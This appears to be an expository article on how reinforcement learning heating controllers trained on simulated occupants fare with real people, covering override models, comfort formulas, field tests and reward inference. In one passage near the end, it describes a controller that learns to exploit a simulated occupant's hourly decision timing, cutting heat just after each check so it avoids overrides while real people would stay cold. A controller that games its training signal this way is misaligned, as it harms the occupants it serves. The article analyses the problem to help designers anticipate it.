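# Robustness of reinforcement learning controllers to differences between simulated and real human users

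## Controllers that learn from simulated people

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Researchers apply this method to heating and cooling in buildings, assistive robots, computer players in cooperative games, and language-model assistants that operate software tools. These controllers all have to deal with people, but they usually practise first on a simulated user, a program that stands in for a person. Robustness here means how well a controller keeps working when real people behave differently from the simulated user.

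Heating is a useful first example because the controller makes one simple decision and the occupant has one obvious way to undo it. A thermostat holds a room at a setpoint, the temperature chosen by a person or a timetable. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative timetable for a heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) system: 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 am to 10 pm, and 60 °F (about 15.6 °C) overnight. Lowering the heating setpoint to save energy is called a setback. Electricity suppliers also want setbacks during demand-response events, usually a few hours of high demand when they ask or pay customers to use less power. A house with electric heating can take part by letting its temperature drift down. An occupant who dislikes the result can restore the old setpoint at the thermostat,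 which is called an override.

### One heating controller, step by step

A learned controller replaces the timetable. Suppose it acts every fifteen minutes. It receives an observation (indoor and outdoor temperature, the time, the price of electricity, perhaps a signal from a motion sensor) and chooses an action, here a setpoint. Fifteen minutes later it receives a reward, for instance the negative of the energy cost over that period, minus a penalty if the room was uncomfortable. The controller is also called the policy. It is the rule that turns observations into actions, and nowadays it is usually a neural network.

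Training tries to raise the return, the total reward over an episode, which might be a simulated day or a simulated winter. Most designs give later rewards less weight. In the standard form, which Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, set out, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1.

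In an invented example, a setback earns one point in each of the four steps in an hour, then provokes an override that loses five points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the return is 3.94 − 4.80 = −0.86, so the controller does better to leave the heating alone and score zero. With γ = 0.9, the return is 3.44 − 3.28 = +0.16, so the setback is better. If the occupant never touches the thermostat, the setback is better with either value. The best action therefore depends on the γ the designer chooses and on how the occupant reacts, which the designer has to guess.

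Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(x, u) of the return that follows from taking action u in situation x. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u) ]

Here x′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions u′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Early on, the controller explores by trying many actions more or less at random. As the estimates settle, it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. The formula has no term for the occupant, whose overrides affect Q only through the rewards and the situations that follow. Q therefore comes to reflect the simulated person's habits without representing them separately. It still reflects them at deployment, when an engineer connects the trained policy to a real thermostat. Some controllers keep learning after deployment,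 while others stay fixed.

### Where a person enters the loop

In *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction*, Lee, He and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for a small private office with one simulated occupant. The occupant arrives at a random time between 8 and 9 am, leaves between 4 and 7 pm, and feels cold, comfortable or hot with probabilities that depend on the air temperature. The simulation therefore models both the occupant's presence and their preference, which determines what counts as comfortable. Presence matters because an empty room doesn't need to be kept comfortable, and because bodies and office equipment give off heat.

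People also act on the system by overriding the controller's decision or by opening a window, which changes how fast the room cools but not the decision.

Finally, people can supply the reward. A designer may calculate discomfort from a formula, but may also ask occupants how they feel or count every override as a penalty. If overrides count as penalties, an occupant who turns up the dial warms the room, cancels the controller's action and marks that action as bad. Someone who feels cold and puts on a jumper instead sends no signal, so a controller that learns only from overrides will treat that person as comfortable.

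The controller cannot observe much of this. A motion sensor can roughly detect whether someone is present, but ordinary thermostats do not measure how patient that person is. Basic reinforcement learning theory assumes that the controller observes the complete state of its surroundings, and Lee and colleagues stress that this assumption fails in buildings with limited sensors. They trained on the incomplete observations anyway and got reasonable performance, though only in simulation.

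### Why engineers simulate people at all

Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020), in *Gnu-RL*, collected published training times for HVAC controllers that learn by trial and error and found that training typically took years of building operation. One controller needed 5 million steps, or 47.5 years, to match an ordinary feedback controller. Another began by copying an expert's decisions and still needed about one more year. No household would wait that long, but a simulator can cover the same period quickly.

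Training on real occupants would also be unpleasant for them, because the controller learns by exploring and would sometimes let a bedroom get too cold before learning not to. Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings* that training in a live building could cause discomfort and damage equipment. They add that a building's own records may cover too few situations to replace a simulator.

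Some groups do not use a simulator. Chen and colleagues first trained their controller on historical data from the existing one. Mulayim and colleagues ran a modified version of that method for a month in an occupied house in Indiana, where it drew three reports of discomfort, one shortly after deployment. Historical data are also limited because they show how residents behaved under the old setpoints and contain little evidence of what the same residents would do under an untried setback.

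Training controllers in simulators is still the norm. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that every reinforcement learning field paper in their review trained its controller in a simulator before deployment. That is slightly too strong, since Mulayim and colleagues list the controller in one of the same tests, in a room in Leuven, as having learned entirely online.

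### How few controllers have reached real buildings

Khabbazi and colleagues report that about 11% of reinforcement learning studies on building control took place in real buildings, citing *Reinforcement learning for building controls* (Wang and Hong, July 2020). That review covered 77 studies, so 11% amounts to eight or nine.

Some other counts are higher and some are lower. *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings*, a review of work since 2019, gives 23%. In *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality*, Otoo, Lu and colleagues found in July 2026 that 8 of 130 studies, about 6%, had reached a field site or testbed, but they included every kind of AI-driven control. Khabbazi and colleagues found 4% of 2,892 papers, a total that includes work on model predictive control, an older method that plans ahead with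 an explicit model of the building. These counts cover different sets of studies, so they cannot show a trend, but in all of them most of the research was done only in simulation.

Field tests in real buildings may also have no occupants. Of the 206 field tests that Khabbazi and colleagues examined, 45 took place in laboratories, which are typically unoccupied. Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of earlier reinforcement learning tests in homes, spread over four studies. None of the percentages is limited to controllers that occupants were free to override, and the share of those controllers can only be smaller.

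### Three differences between people and their models

Model mismatch is any difference between the simulated user and the people the controller will serve. It has several causes, which call for different remedies.

The model may be wrong about the person it represents. Columbia Building Energy Research Lab's *Research Projects* notes that standard energy models often assume a nine-to-five schedule, although New Yorkers include night-shift workers, early-morning caregivers and artists who keep late hours. Observing a household more closely would correct this error.

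A perfect model of a night-shift worker is still a bad model of the caregiver next door, so a manufacturer that ships one controller to both needs to know how much households vary. People also change. Someone who tolerated temperature setbacks in November may lose patience by February, fall ill, or start working from home, and a model that fitted well at installation goes out of date. More data from November will not help, so the controller has to keep adjusting or its training has to include people who change.

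A single statistic can hide whether discomfort varies between people or from day to day for the same person. If a survey finds that occupants feel cold 30% of the time at 19 °C, this could mean that every occupant feels cold on three days in ten, or that three occupants in ten feel cold every day. A simulator that samples each occupant's comfort independently each day reproduces the first case, and the controller learns a policy that allows an occasional cold day. In the second case, the same policy leaves three households in ten cold all winter, and a better controller would first identify which type of occupant lives in the home. Training also often includes too little variety in general. *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings* criticizes common methods for training on too narrow a range of occupancy schedules, electricity prices and weather.

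### Errors in the model of the building

The simulated building can also be wrong, and those errors have different effects. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Columbia Building Energy Research Lab, 2025) describes how Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard used deep Q-learning, the neural-network form of the algorithm above, to train controllers on four models of one residential test house. The models differed in insulation and air leakage, which put their heat-loss coefficients (how quickly a building loses heat for each degree of difference from the outdoors) roughly 30% apart. All four controllers then kept the real house within 1 °C of the setpoint.

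This result is not evidence about people, because the experiment as described gave nobody the chance to override anything. The lab's account mentions no residents, and its project description, *Developing Building Modeling Environments for HVAC Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calls the site of its real-world tests a test facility, so probably nobody lived there. The controllers could tolerate the error because a controller that measures the indoor temperature at every step can add heat when the room turns out colder than expected. It cannot measure an occupant's annoyance in the same way, and the occupant overrides it only after it has made the mistake.

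Even for buildings, this tolerance has limits. In an earlier simulation study, *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kerr and Howard trained controllers on four simplified models and tested them for a week on a detailed one. Only the controller trained on the most complete of the four controlled the building suitably. The simpler models represented the building's thermal mass, its capacity to store heat, so poorly that their controllers left it consistently too warm or too cold.

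The real test house also had more thermal mass than its models did. This did not harm ordinary temperature control, but the Columbia researchers caution that model accuracy may matter more for demand response. During a setback, thermal mass largely determines how soon the room gets cold, and therefore when an occupant overrides the thermostat. If a house cools faster than its model, a tolerant resident will override early and look impatient in the records.

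Prakash and colleagues report that a wrong assumption can lead a controller to incur twice the expected costs in a real building. Their controller managed air supply and battery storage in a single-zone experimental building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, under a tariff that added $1.20 per kilowatt-hour to a base price of $0.13 between 4 and 9 pm. The wrong assumption was that the battery would charge and discharge exactly as commanded. Over 24 hours, energy costs with the real battery were more than double those with an idealised battery that did so. One day with one battery is weak evidence for a general rule about costs, and the test provides no evidence about human behaviour.

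They also trained two controllers with identical settings except for the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. Given the same live data, the controllers' supply-air temperature setpoints differed by 4.28 °C on average. Training on partly calibrated fan data instead of well-calibrated data changed the same setpoint by 3.87 °C. Chance in training therefore affected the controller's decisions about as much as an error in the model did, so researchers need to train each controller several times before attributing a difference between two controllers to their simulated occupants.

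## Building a simulated occupant

To train a heating controller on simulated people, a designer must first model an occupant. At a minimum, the model specifies when the occupant is home and which temperatures they find comfortable. More detailed models also specify when the occupant adjusts the thermostat and by how much. Each addition requires more data about real people, and many studies use only the simplest version.

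### Timetables and comfort bands

The simplest simulated occupant consists of a timetable and a comfort band, a range of temperatures around the setpoint that the simulation counts as comfortable. *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response* (Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common assumption, usually with a band that reaches 1 to 3 °C from the setpoint. The paper's own version, for heat pumps in winter, applies no penalty while the room is at most 2 °C below the setpoint. Below that, the penalty is the whole deviation from the setpoint raised to a power between 1 and 2, which differs from house to house. With a setpoint of 21 °C, the penalty is zero at 19.1 °C and at least 2.1 points at 18.9 °C. This version also penalizes temperatures above the setpoint as wasted heat, so the controller learns to keep the room slightly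 cool.

This occupant never takes any action, such as turning up the thermostat at 19.1 °C or opening a window at 23 °C. Yet Sharma (2025) writes in *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications* that occupant behaviour can make energy use in identical buildings vary by up to 300%. A single temperature band also suits some people badly. Under ASHRAE 55, the main US comfort standard, even the recommended range of roughly 21 to 24 °C in full clothing leaves about one person in five uncomfortable.

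Most automatic control systems in non-residential buildings treat occupants as passive recipients, according to *Current trends and future directions for addressing multi-domain occupant demands* (Martinez-Alcaraz, de la Barra and colleagues, 2026). Only 14 of the 43 studies in the review involved real occupants.

### Fanger's predicted mean vote

A comfort band depends only on temperature, but someone in a thick jumper and someone in a T-shirt feel the same room differently. Engineers often use the predicted mean vote (PMV), which P. O. Fanger published in 1970. Its six inputs are air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, humidity, air speed, clothing and physical activity. The formula estimates the difference between the heat the body produces and the heat it loses, and converts this to a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The output is the predicted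 average vote of a large group of people in those conditions.

A second formula converts the vote into a predicted percentage of dissatisfied people:

PPD = 100 − 95 · exp(−0.03353·PMV⁴ − 0.2179·PMV²)

It gives 5% at neutral, 26% at −1 and 77% at −2. A controller can use this percentage directly as a penalty. Liu, Wu and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing HVAC energy management through multi-zone occupant-centric approach*, did so for a simulated office with five zones. Their reward is

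r = −d × (sum of PPD over the zones) − b × (electricity cost)

where d and b set the balance between comfort and money. They made clothing depend on the outdoor temperature at 6 am, and added random variation to presence, clothing and activity. Everyone in a zone still dresses and moves alike, and the behaviour model has no overrides.

Fanger derived PMV from climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mostly of college age. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, compared PMV predictions with 56,771 votes from people in real buildings around the world. Rounded to the nearest point on the scale, the prediction matched the person's own vote 34% of the time, and the average error was about one point. In homes it matched 25% of the time. Always predicting "neutral" would have been right 41% of the time, since 23,035 of the votes were neutral.

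Fanger designed the PMV formula to predict a group's average vote, so individual votes are a hard test for it, but it predicted averages poorly too. Cheung and colleagues' best-fitting line for the average vote is 0.41 × PMV + 0.16, so when the formula predicts −3 (cold), the average vote is only about −1.1 (slightly cool).

Winter setbacks push rooms towards the cold end of the scale, where PMV's predictions are worst. Predictions of "cold" matched 7% of votes and predictions of "cool" matched 11%, both below the 14% expected from picking one of the seven ratings at random. Du, Lian and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*, also found that accuracy fell towards the ends of the scale in a Chinese database, especially on the cool side. In Cheung and colleagues' data, people found the temperature acceptable in about three quarters of votes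 where PMV predicted cold or cool, and unacceptable in about a quarter of votes where it predicted neutral. A controller trained on PMV would therefore tend to avoid setbacks that most residents would accept, and would miss complaints in rooms that PMV rates as neutral.

Cheung and colleagues also built a simple model that used only air temperature, and it predicted the votes in this database better than PMV did. Even a model that predicted how people feel perfectly would not predict what they do when they feel too hot or too cold.

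### Override probabilities from Quebec thermostats

Thermostat records can be used to model some occupant behavior. Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, started with winter records from 701 homes whose owners had shared their data through ecobee, a thermostat manufacturer. To separate overrides caused by discomfort from those made before going out or to save money, they kept only the homes where raising the setpoint had at least a weak negative correlation with indoor temperature (below −0.20). This left 119 homes, so the model describes people who turn up the heating because they are cold and leaves out the other 83% of homes.

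The researchers sorted the 119 homes into two clusters by the average indoor temperature at the moment of an override. In the 64 "Average" homes, people raised the setpoint at 21.0 °C on average. In the 55 "Tolerant" homes they did so at 19.2 °C. For each cluster the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(override) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·T)))

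Here T is the indoor temperature in °C and p is the probability that the occupant raises the setpoint within the next hour. The constants a and b depend on the cluster and the time of day. For Average occupants in the morning and evening, a = 17.8 and b = −1.03. At 19 °C, a + b·T = 17.8 − 19.57 = −1.77, so p = 1/(1 + e^1.77), or about 0.15. For Tolerant occupants, a = 12.1 and b = −0.82, so p is about 0.03 at the same temperature. If the room stays at 19 °C for a three-hour morning event, the chance of at least one override is about 38% with an Average occupant and 9% with a Tolerant one.

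The same constants give these hourly probabilities at other temperatures:

| Indoor temperature | Average occupant | Tolerant occupant |
|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 2% | 0.6% |
| 20 °C | 6% | 1% |
| 19 °C | 15% | 3% |
| 18 °C | 32% | 7% |
| 17 °C | 57% | 14% |

When an override occurs, a second model classifies the change in setpoint as smaller or larger than 0.5 °C. The model is a random forest, which takes a vote among 300 decision trees. It uses the setpoint, the previous setpoint and the earlier gap between room temperature and setpoint, and is right about 80% of the time. In the later control simulations, the new setpoint holds for four hours before the schedule resumes.

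The logistic curve does not account for how long an occupant has been cold, so in a room at 18 °C, someone who has been cold all evening is as likely to act as someone who sat down five minutes ago. It also leaves out the household's history. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, a study of about 5,000 US households, identifies temperature, housing type, earlier overrides and earlier exposure to demand-response events as influences on overriding.

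Kaspar and colleagues based part of the fit on assumptions. They had no override data below 14.5 °C and assumed that the occupant would always override the thermostat at those temperatures. Many thermostats did not record whether anyone was home, so they assumed that people were home 70% of the time and removed records at random to match. They also warn that the curve predicts too few overrides at comfortable temperatures and too many at uncomfortable ones. Most real overrides happen at around 20 °C because rooms are so often at that temperature.

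### What overrides do to the savings

In the later control study, Kaspar and colleagues put these occupants into ten simulated houses and trained a controller for each house. They used CityLearn, an open-source simulator for controlling energy use in groups of buildings. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes the override model as one of the simulator's components and explains how to fit a new one to thermostat data from another region, with separate models for each season. The existing model's constants come only from Quebec winter data.

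Five houses had Average occupants and five had Tolerant ones. Each controller chose how much power the heat pump used every hour. The researchers trained the controllers on weather from early 2020 and early 2021 and tested them on weather from January to March 2022. The test included 25 demand-response events, each lasting three or four hours, during the coldest morning and evening periods. In every event, the schedule lowered the setpoint by 2 °F (1.1 °C).

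Kaspar and colleagues compared controllers serving passive occupants with a 2 °C comfort band and controllers serving occupants who could override at any hour. The baseline was a house on its normal heating schedule, with no learned controller and no setbacks. During events, the average house used 22% less electricity than the baseline when occupants were passive and 17% less when they could override. Over the whole three months, the savings were 11% and 8%. If the override model is right, an electricity supplier that planned its events with the comfort band would overestimate its savings during them by nearly 30%.

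Individual houses varied much more. The difference between the comfort-band and override results ranged from less than 1% to 34%, and one house with overrides used about 2% more electricity during events than in the baseline. A controller has to work in each individual house, so it can't average out these differences as a supplier with thousands of customers can.

Overrides may not explain all of the difference. The controllers with passive occupants trained separately from those with overriding occupants, and Kaspar and colleagues report only one result for each house. They put the gap in Building 2 at about 30%, yet its occupants overrode only six times during events, the fewest of any house. Chance in training could account for part of that gap, as it did for the two controllers at Berkeley that differed only in their random seed. Descriptions of the comfort-band controllers also differ.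 Nweye and colleagues describe them as keeping to the normal schedule during events, but in the later journal article they apply the same setbacks with and without overrides. The comparison tests the effect of overriding only if the journal article's description is correct.

The simulated occupants made 692 overrides in the test winter. Of these, 143, or about 21%, fell in demand-response hours, which made up about 4% of the time. The abstract of an October 2025 talk by Kaspar, *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, instead gives about 21% as the share of events in which occupants overrode the setbacks. The article does not report that share. An event can include more than one override, since one house had 33 overrides in 25 events.

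The average across all ten houses was 0.57 overrides per house per event. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) found an override rate of 12.9% among 6,389 real thermostats in North America, but this is only a rough comparison because those events took place in summer and targeted air conditioning.

The name "Tolerant" is misleading because it refers to the temperature people prefer, not their patience with a setback. Occupants of the five Tolerant homes made 444 overrides, compared with 248 in the five Average homes. Tolerant occupants had scheduled setpoints of about 19 to 20 °C, against 21 to 21.5 °C for Average ones, so their rooms were already cooler when an event began. When a room is 1.1 °C below its usual setpoint, the morning and evening curves give both types an override probability of about 5% per hour.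 The houses also differed in insulation, air leakage and heat-pump size, so the totals cannot show which type overrides more.

In one Tolerant home, the four-hour hold expired before the house had warmed to the temperature the occupant wanted. The room had fallen below 16 °C, and the occupant raised the setpoint several times, up to 22 °C. By the time the house reached 22 °C hours later, the setpoint had returned to just under 20 °C, and the controller was incurring penalties for overheating. Kaspar and colleagues think swings like this probably helped make electricity demand more uneven than in the baseline.

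The controllers learned to provoke fewer and smaller overrides over ten rounds of training. The reward does not penalize overrides directly, but an override raises the setpoint. A room that was 1.5 °C below the setpoint, which carries no penalty, may then be more than 2 °C below it, which lowers the reward.

It is unclear how much of this learning would carry over to another household. Kaspar and colleagues tested each controller with the type of occupant it had trained on, so they did not find out how a controller trained on an Average occupant would perform with a Tolerant one. No real residents took part. The simulated houses were occupied at least 90% of the time, which left the controller few empty hours to exploit.

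In *Achieving precise cooling load management for grid-responsive office buildings considering occupant preference*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for cooling in two offices, measuring how much of the time the controller kept the cooling rate within 10% of its target. Overrides clearly reduced that share in both offices when occupants preferred cool rooms, but had no significant effect when they preferred warm ones. When they preferred temperatures in between, the drop was obvious only in the small office. The error from leaving overrides out of a simulation therefore seems to depend on both the occupants and the building.

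### How soon an override comes

The Quebec occupants can act only once an hour. That is too coarse for a controller that decides every fifteen minutes, and it cannot show whether an occupant tolerated the cold for five minutes or fifty-five. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, used records from 27,764 ecobee thermostats to model how long occupants wait before overriding a setpoint. They measured the size of each override and the time since the previous setpoint change.

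Large overrides came sooner. Half of the 2 °F (1.1 °C) overrides had happened after about 30 minutes, and half of the 8 °F (4.4 °C) ones after about 15. For heating, the exact figures were 28 and 15 minutes in homes with one occupant, and 30 and 17 minutes in all homes. Kane and Sharma also fitted a curve to the heating data from single-occupant homes:

t = 0.58 · exp(−0.074·d)

where t is the median delay in hours and d is the size of the override in °F. The curve gives 30 minutes for 2 °F but 19 minutes for 8 °F, so it is somewhat slow for large overrides.

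These delays describe only the overrides that happened. Kane and Sharma analyzed only overrides made within two hours of the previous setpoint change, in homes where motion sensors had indicated someone's presence throughout. A household that tolerates a setback all evening is not counted in the median, so Kane and Sharma's conclusion that half of occupants will correct a 2 °F error within about 30 minutes is too strong. A designer could use the delays to decide when a simulated override occurs, but would need something like the Quebec curve to decide whether it occurs.

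Another difficulty is that d measures the occupant's correction, while the controller chooses the setback. Kane and Sharma assume that the correction shows how uncomfortable the person was. But people often misjudge the correction. More than half of the overrides in single-occupant homes followed an earlier manual change by the same person. The data contained too few demand-response events to analyze separately.

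About a fifth of the overrides came within ten minutes of a setpoint change, often before the room could have cooled much. Kane and Sharma suggest that these occupants noticed the change at the thermostat or expected it. A model that depends only on room temperature cannot reproduce these early overrides, and a controller trained with such a model might learn that the first few minutes of a setback are safe from overrides.

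The length of an event also affects how often occupants override it. Kane and Sharma cite a utility's pilot programme in Worcester, Massachusetts, in which 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event and up to 30% did so in an eight-hour event. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* uses more than 151,000 thermostat interactions and a dynamic model of occupant behaviour to estimate the effect of giving each household its own setback.

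### Occupants played by language models

A language model can simulate an occupant from a written description, such as "a retired teacher who feels the cold, worries about the electricity bill and has grandchildren staying for the weekend". At each step, the simulator adds the temperature, the time and recent events to this description. The language model returns an action, perhaps raising the setpoint by one degree, and the simulator carries it out.

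Researchers have begun to build occupants of this kind. *Negotiating Comfort* (2025) simulates residents with different personalities who negotiate over comfort in shared housing. *IndoorWorld* (2025) simulates several agents who carry out physical tasks and interact socially in an indoor environment. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) cites a framework that uses language-model occupants to evaluate heating and cooling controllers and accounts for individual differences and people moving around.

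Unlike the logistic curve, these occupants can have memories, reasons and housemates. But unless someone fits them to thermostat records, there is no guarantee that they override as often as real people do. A language model can give a convincing reason for turning up the heating at 20 °C even if hardly anyone would, and its choices may change with the wording of the description. Designers therefore need to check its behaviour against real households before training a controller on it.

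The amount of computation is another obstacle. In the Quebec study, ten passes through two winters required about 43,000 hourly decisions per house. A logistic curve can compute these almost instantly, but a language model would have to generate a separate reply for each, and four times as many at fifteen-minute steps. A designer could collect replies for a few thousand situations in advance and fit a small, fast model to them. That model would account for the occupant's memories and housemates only if the designer included them among its inputs.

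## Why a controller tuned to one simulated person fails with another

Suppose a heating controller has to choose a setback of 1, 2 or 3 °C for the evening. If the occupant leaves the thermostat alone, a setback of d degrees earns d points. If the occupant overrides it, the controller gets −2 points instead. When the probability of an override is p, the expected return is

(1 − p) × d − 2p

Two invented occupants respond differently. The patient occupant rarely overrides a setback, and the quick occupant soon does.

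| Setback | Patient: chance of override | Patient: expected return | Quick: chance of override | Quick: expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 °C | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 °C | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | −1.00 |

A controller trained with the patient occupant chooses a 3 °C setback, which has an expected return of 2.00 points with that occupant. With the quick occupant, the same setback averages −1.00, while a 1 °C setback would average 0.70. The controller's regret, which is the return of the best controller for that person minus its own return, is therefore 1.70. A controller trained with the quick occupant chooses a 1 °C setback, which averages 0.85 with the patient occupant instead of 2.00, a smaller regret of 1.15.

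Training worked as intended in both cases. More training would not help, because the controller has already found the best setback for the simulated person it was trained on. The two occupants are also hard to tell apart when the setback is small. At 1 °C, one overrides it 5% of the time and the other 10%, but at 3 °C the rates are 20% and 80%. A designer whose records include no setbacks above 1 °C could reasonably treat them as the same kind of person.

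### How optimization finds the model's errors

A controller chooses the action with the highest estimated return. That action is more likely than the others to be one whose return the model overestimates. Suppose there are ten ways of timing a setback, each truly worth 1 point, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.77 on average. With a hundred options, it will be about 2.25. Searching more options therefore increases the overestimate for the chosen action, even though the model is no less accurate.

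The disappointment is harmless there because all the options are equally good, but overestimation does harm when it is largest for bad actions, as it is with the two occupants. When the real person is the quick occupant, the patient model overestimates the return by 0.15 at 1 °C, 1.20 at 2 °C and 3.00 at 3 °C, and the controller picks 3 °C.

A controller trained by trial and error can learn to exploit some of the errors in a simulated person's behavior. The simulated Quebec occupants, for example, decide once an hour whether to override, based on the temperature at that moment. If a designer pairs one of them with a controller that acts every fifteen minutes in a small room with a fast heater, the controller can learn to cut the heating just after each decision and warm the room again in time for the next. In the simulation this avoids most overrides and still saves energy, so training rewards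 it. A real person would feel cold for much of the hour and could override the controller at any point. The designer could not detect this problem from the controller's score in the simulator.

### Temperatures missing from the records

A controller that saves energy by letting rooms get colder will take them to temperatures that the old schedule avoided, so the simulated user's behaviour at those temperatures is a guess, like the Quebec researchers' assumption about rooms below 14.5 °C.

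An average measure of accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model of the occupant gives the exact probability of an override above 18 °C but underestimates it by 0.4 below that temperature. If the house was below 18 °C for 1% of the recorded hours, the average error over the records is only 0.004, so the model looks accurate. If a new controller keeps the house below 18 °C for 20% of the time, the average error is 0.08, twenty times as large, even though the occupant and the model have not changed.

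Collecting better data on how a building behaves disturbs the people in it, because the temperature has to move well outside its usual range. Mulayim and colleagues faced this problem when preparing their controller for the occupied house in Indiana. They chose to start safely by having it imitate the existing controller, which keeps the temperature inside that range, and knowingly deployed an imperfect model of the house. One fitted value, the coefficient for heat gained from the sun, was negative, which is physically impossible. The controller still learned to avoid the expensive backup heater. They credit the model's physical equations for keeping its predictions within reasonable limits.

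Heat flows from warm to cold in every house, but no comparable equation describes an occupant, and two people in the same 17 °C room can do opposite things. A designer can therefore reasonably trust a building model a little beyond its data, but has much less reason to trust a behavioural model there. Mulayim and colleagues also set a strict minimum temperature of 17 °C, which limited how far the controller could explore, regardless of what its model predicted.

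### Inferring what people want from what they do

So far the designer has known what to reward, but often the designer doesn't and tries to infer from a household's behaviour how much it minds the cold. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward that would explain the household's actions. It needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that connects what people want with what they do.

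An algorithm that infers a person's reward from their actions can get it wrong if it assumes the wrong rule for how they choose those actions. For example, someone who likes 21 °C may set the dial to 25 °C because they believe a higher setting heats the room faster. An algorithm that assumes this person understands the heating will infer that they like 25 °C. A controller that correctly optimizes for this inferred preference will then hold the room at 25 °C and make the person uncomfortable.

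Asking people directly does not fully solve the problem. The residents of the Indiana house had said they preferred 18 °C at certain hours. Two of their three complaints came when the setpoint and the room were at exactly 18 °C, once with −11 °C outside and once with 0 °C. A reward based on distance from the stated preference would have been at its maximum both times. Perhaps the residents were sitting still, had guests, or felt colder than they had expected to when they stated their preference.

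In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate the behavioural model has to be. They measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts a person's action probabilities exactly and grows as the predictions get worse. Their first result is that the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when this error is arbitrarily small in every situation. This holds for any behavioural model and any set of observations, in any task with continuous actions, such as turning a dial to any temperature. There is always a possible person who differs from the model by that little and would most probably have produced exactly those observations, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters exceeds half its largest possible value.

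The proof builds this person by altering their behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose the records contain a setting of 21.37 °C. The invented person strongly prefers 21.37 °C to 21.36 or 21.38 °C. This spike in preference is so narrow that it contains almost no probability, so the person's behaviour is almost identical to the model's. But the inference uses only the recorded points, which is where the spikes are, so the spikes dominate it. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems right.

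Their second result excludes people like that. It assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive cannot become attractive again. Someone who minds the cold more should always be more likely to turn up the heating. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

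where the divergence is averaged over the situations that the person actually encounters. The constant c describes how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. If a household does much the same whether it minds the cold or not, c is small and the guarantee is weak. The assumption can fail, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it does.

The divergence itself can be large for an ordinary misunderstanding. They bound it for people who care less about the future than the model supposes:

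average divergence ≤ 2 × A × R × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, γ̃ is the model's discount factor and γ* is the person's. With two actions, R = 1, γ̃ = 0.99 and γ* = 0.9, the bound is 360. For comparison, a model that gives a 1% probability to something a person always does has a divergence of 4.6. The formula shows that the error shrinks as the discount factors get closer, but with these values the bound is too loose to be useful.

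The experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues first simulated a person heading for a goal past lava in three small grid worlds, where 30% of moves go in an unintended direction. They gave this person either false beliefs about the risk of slipping or too little concern for the future. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, when the algorithm had to infer the pad's position.

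They then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these games and blended it in varying proportions with a near-optimal player to get behavioural models of varying accuracy. As the imitator's share of the blend grew, the error in the inferred position shrank, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

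This is decent evidence for the optimistic view, but it does not address the problem of the two occupants. The researchers pooled all ten players into one imitation, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model fitted to one player is applied to another. They also measured the error in the reward but did not train a controller on the result. They had good reason, because some environments greatly amplify a small disagreement about rewards, and the performance loss has no general limit unless the controller's operating environment is known.

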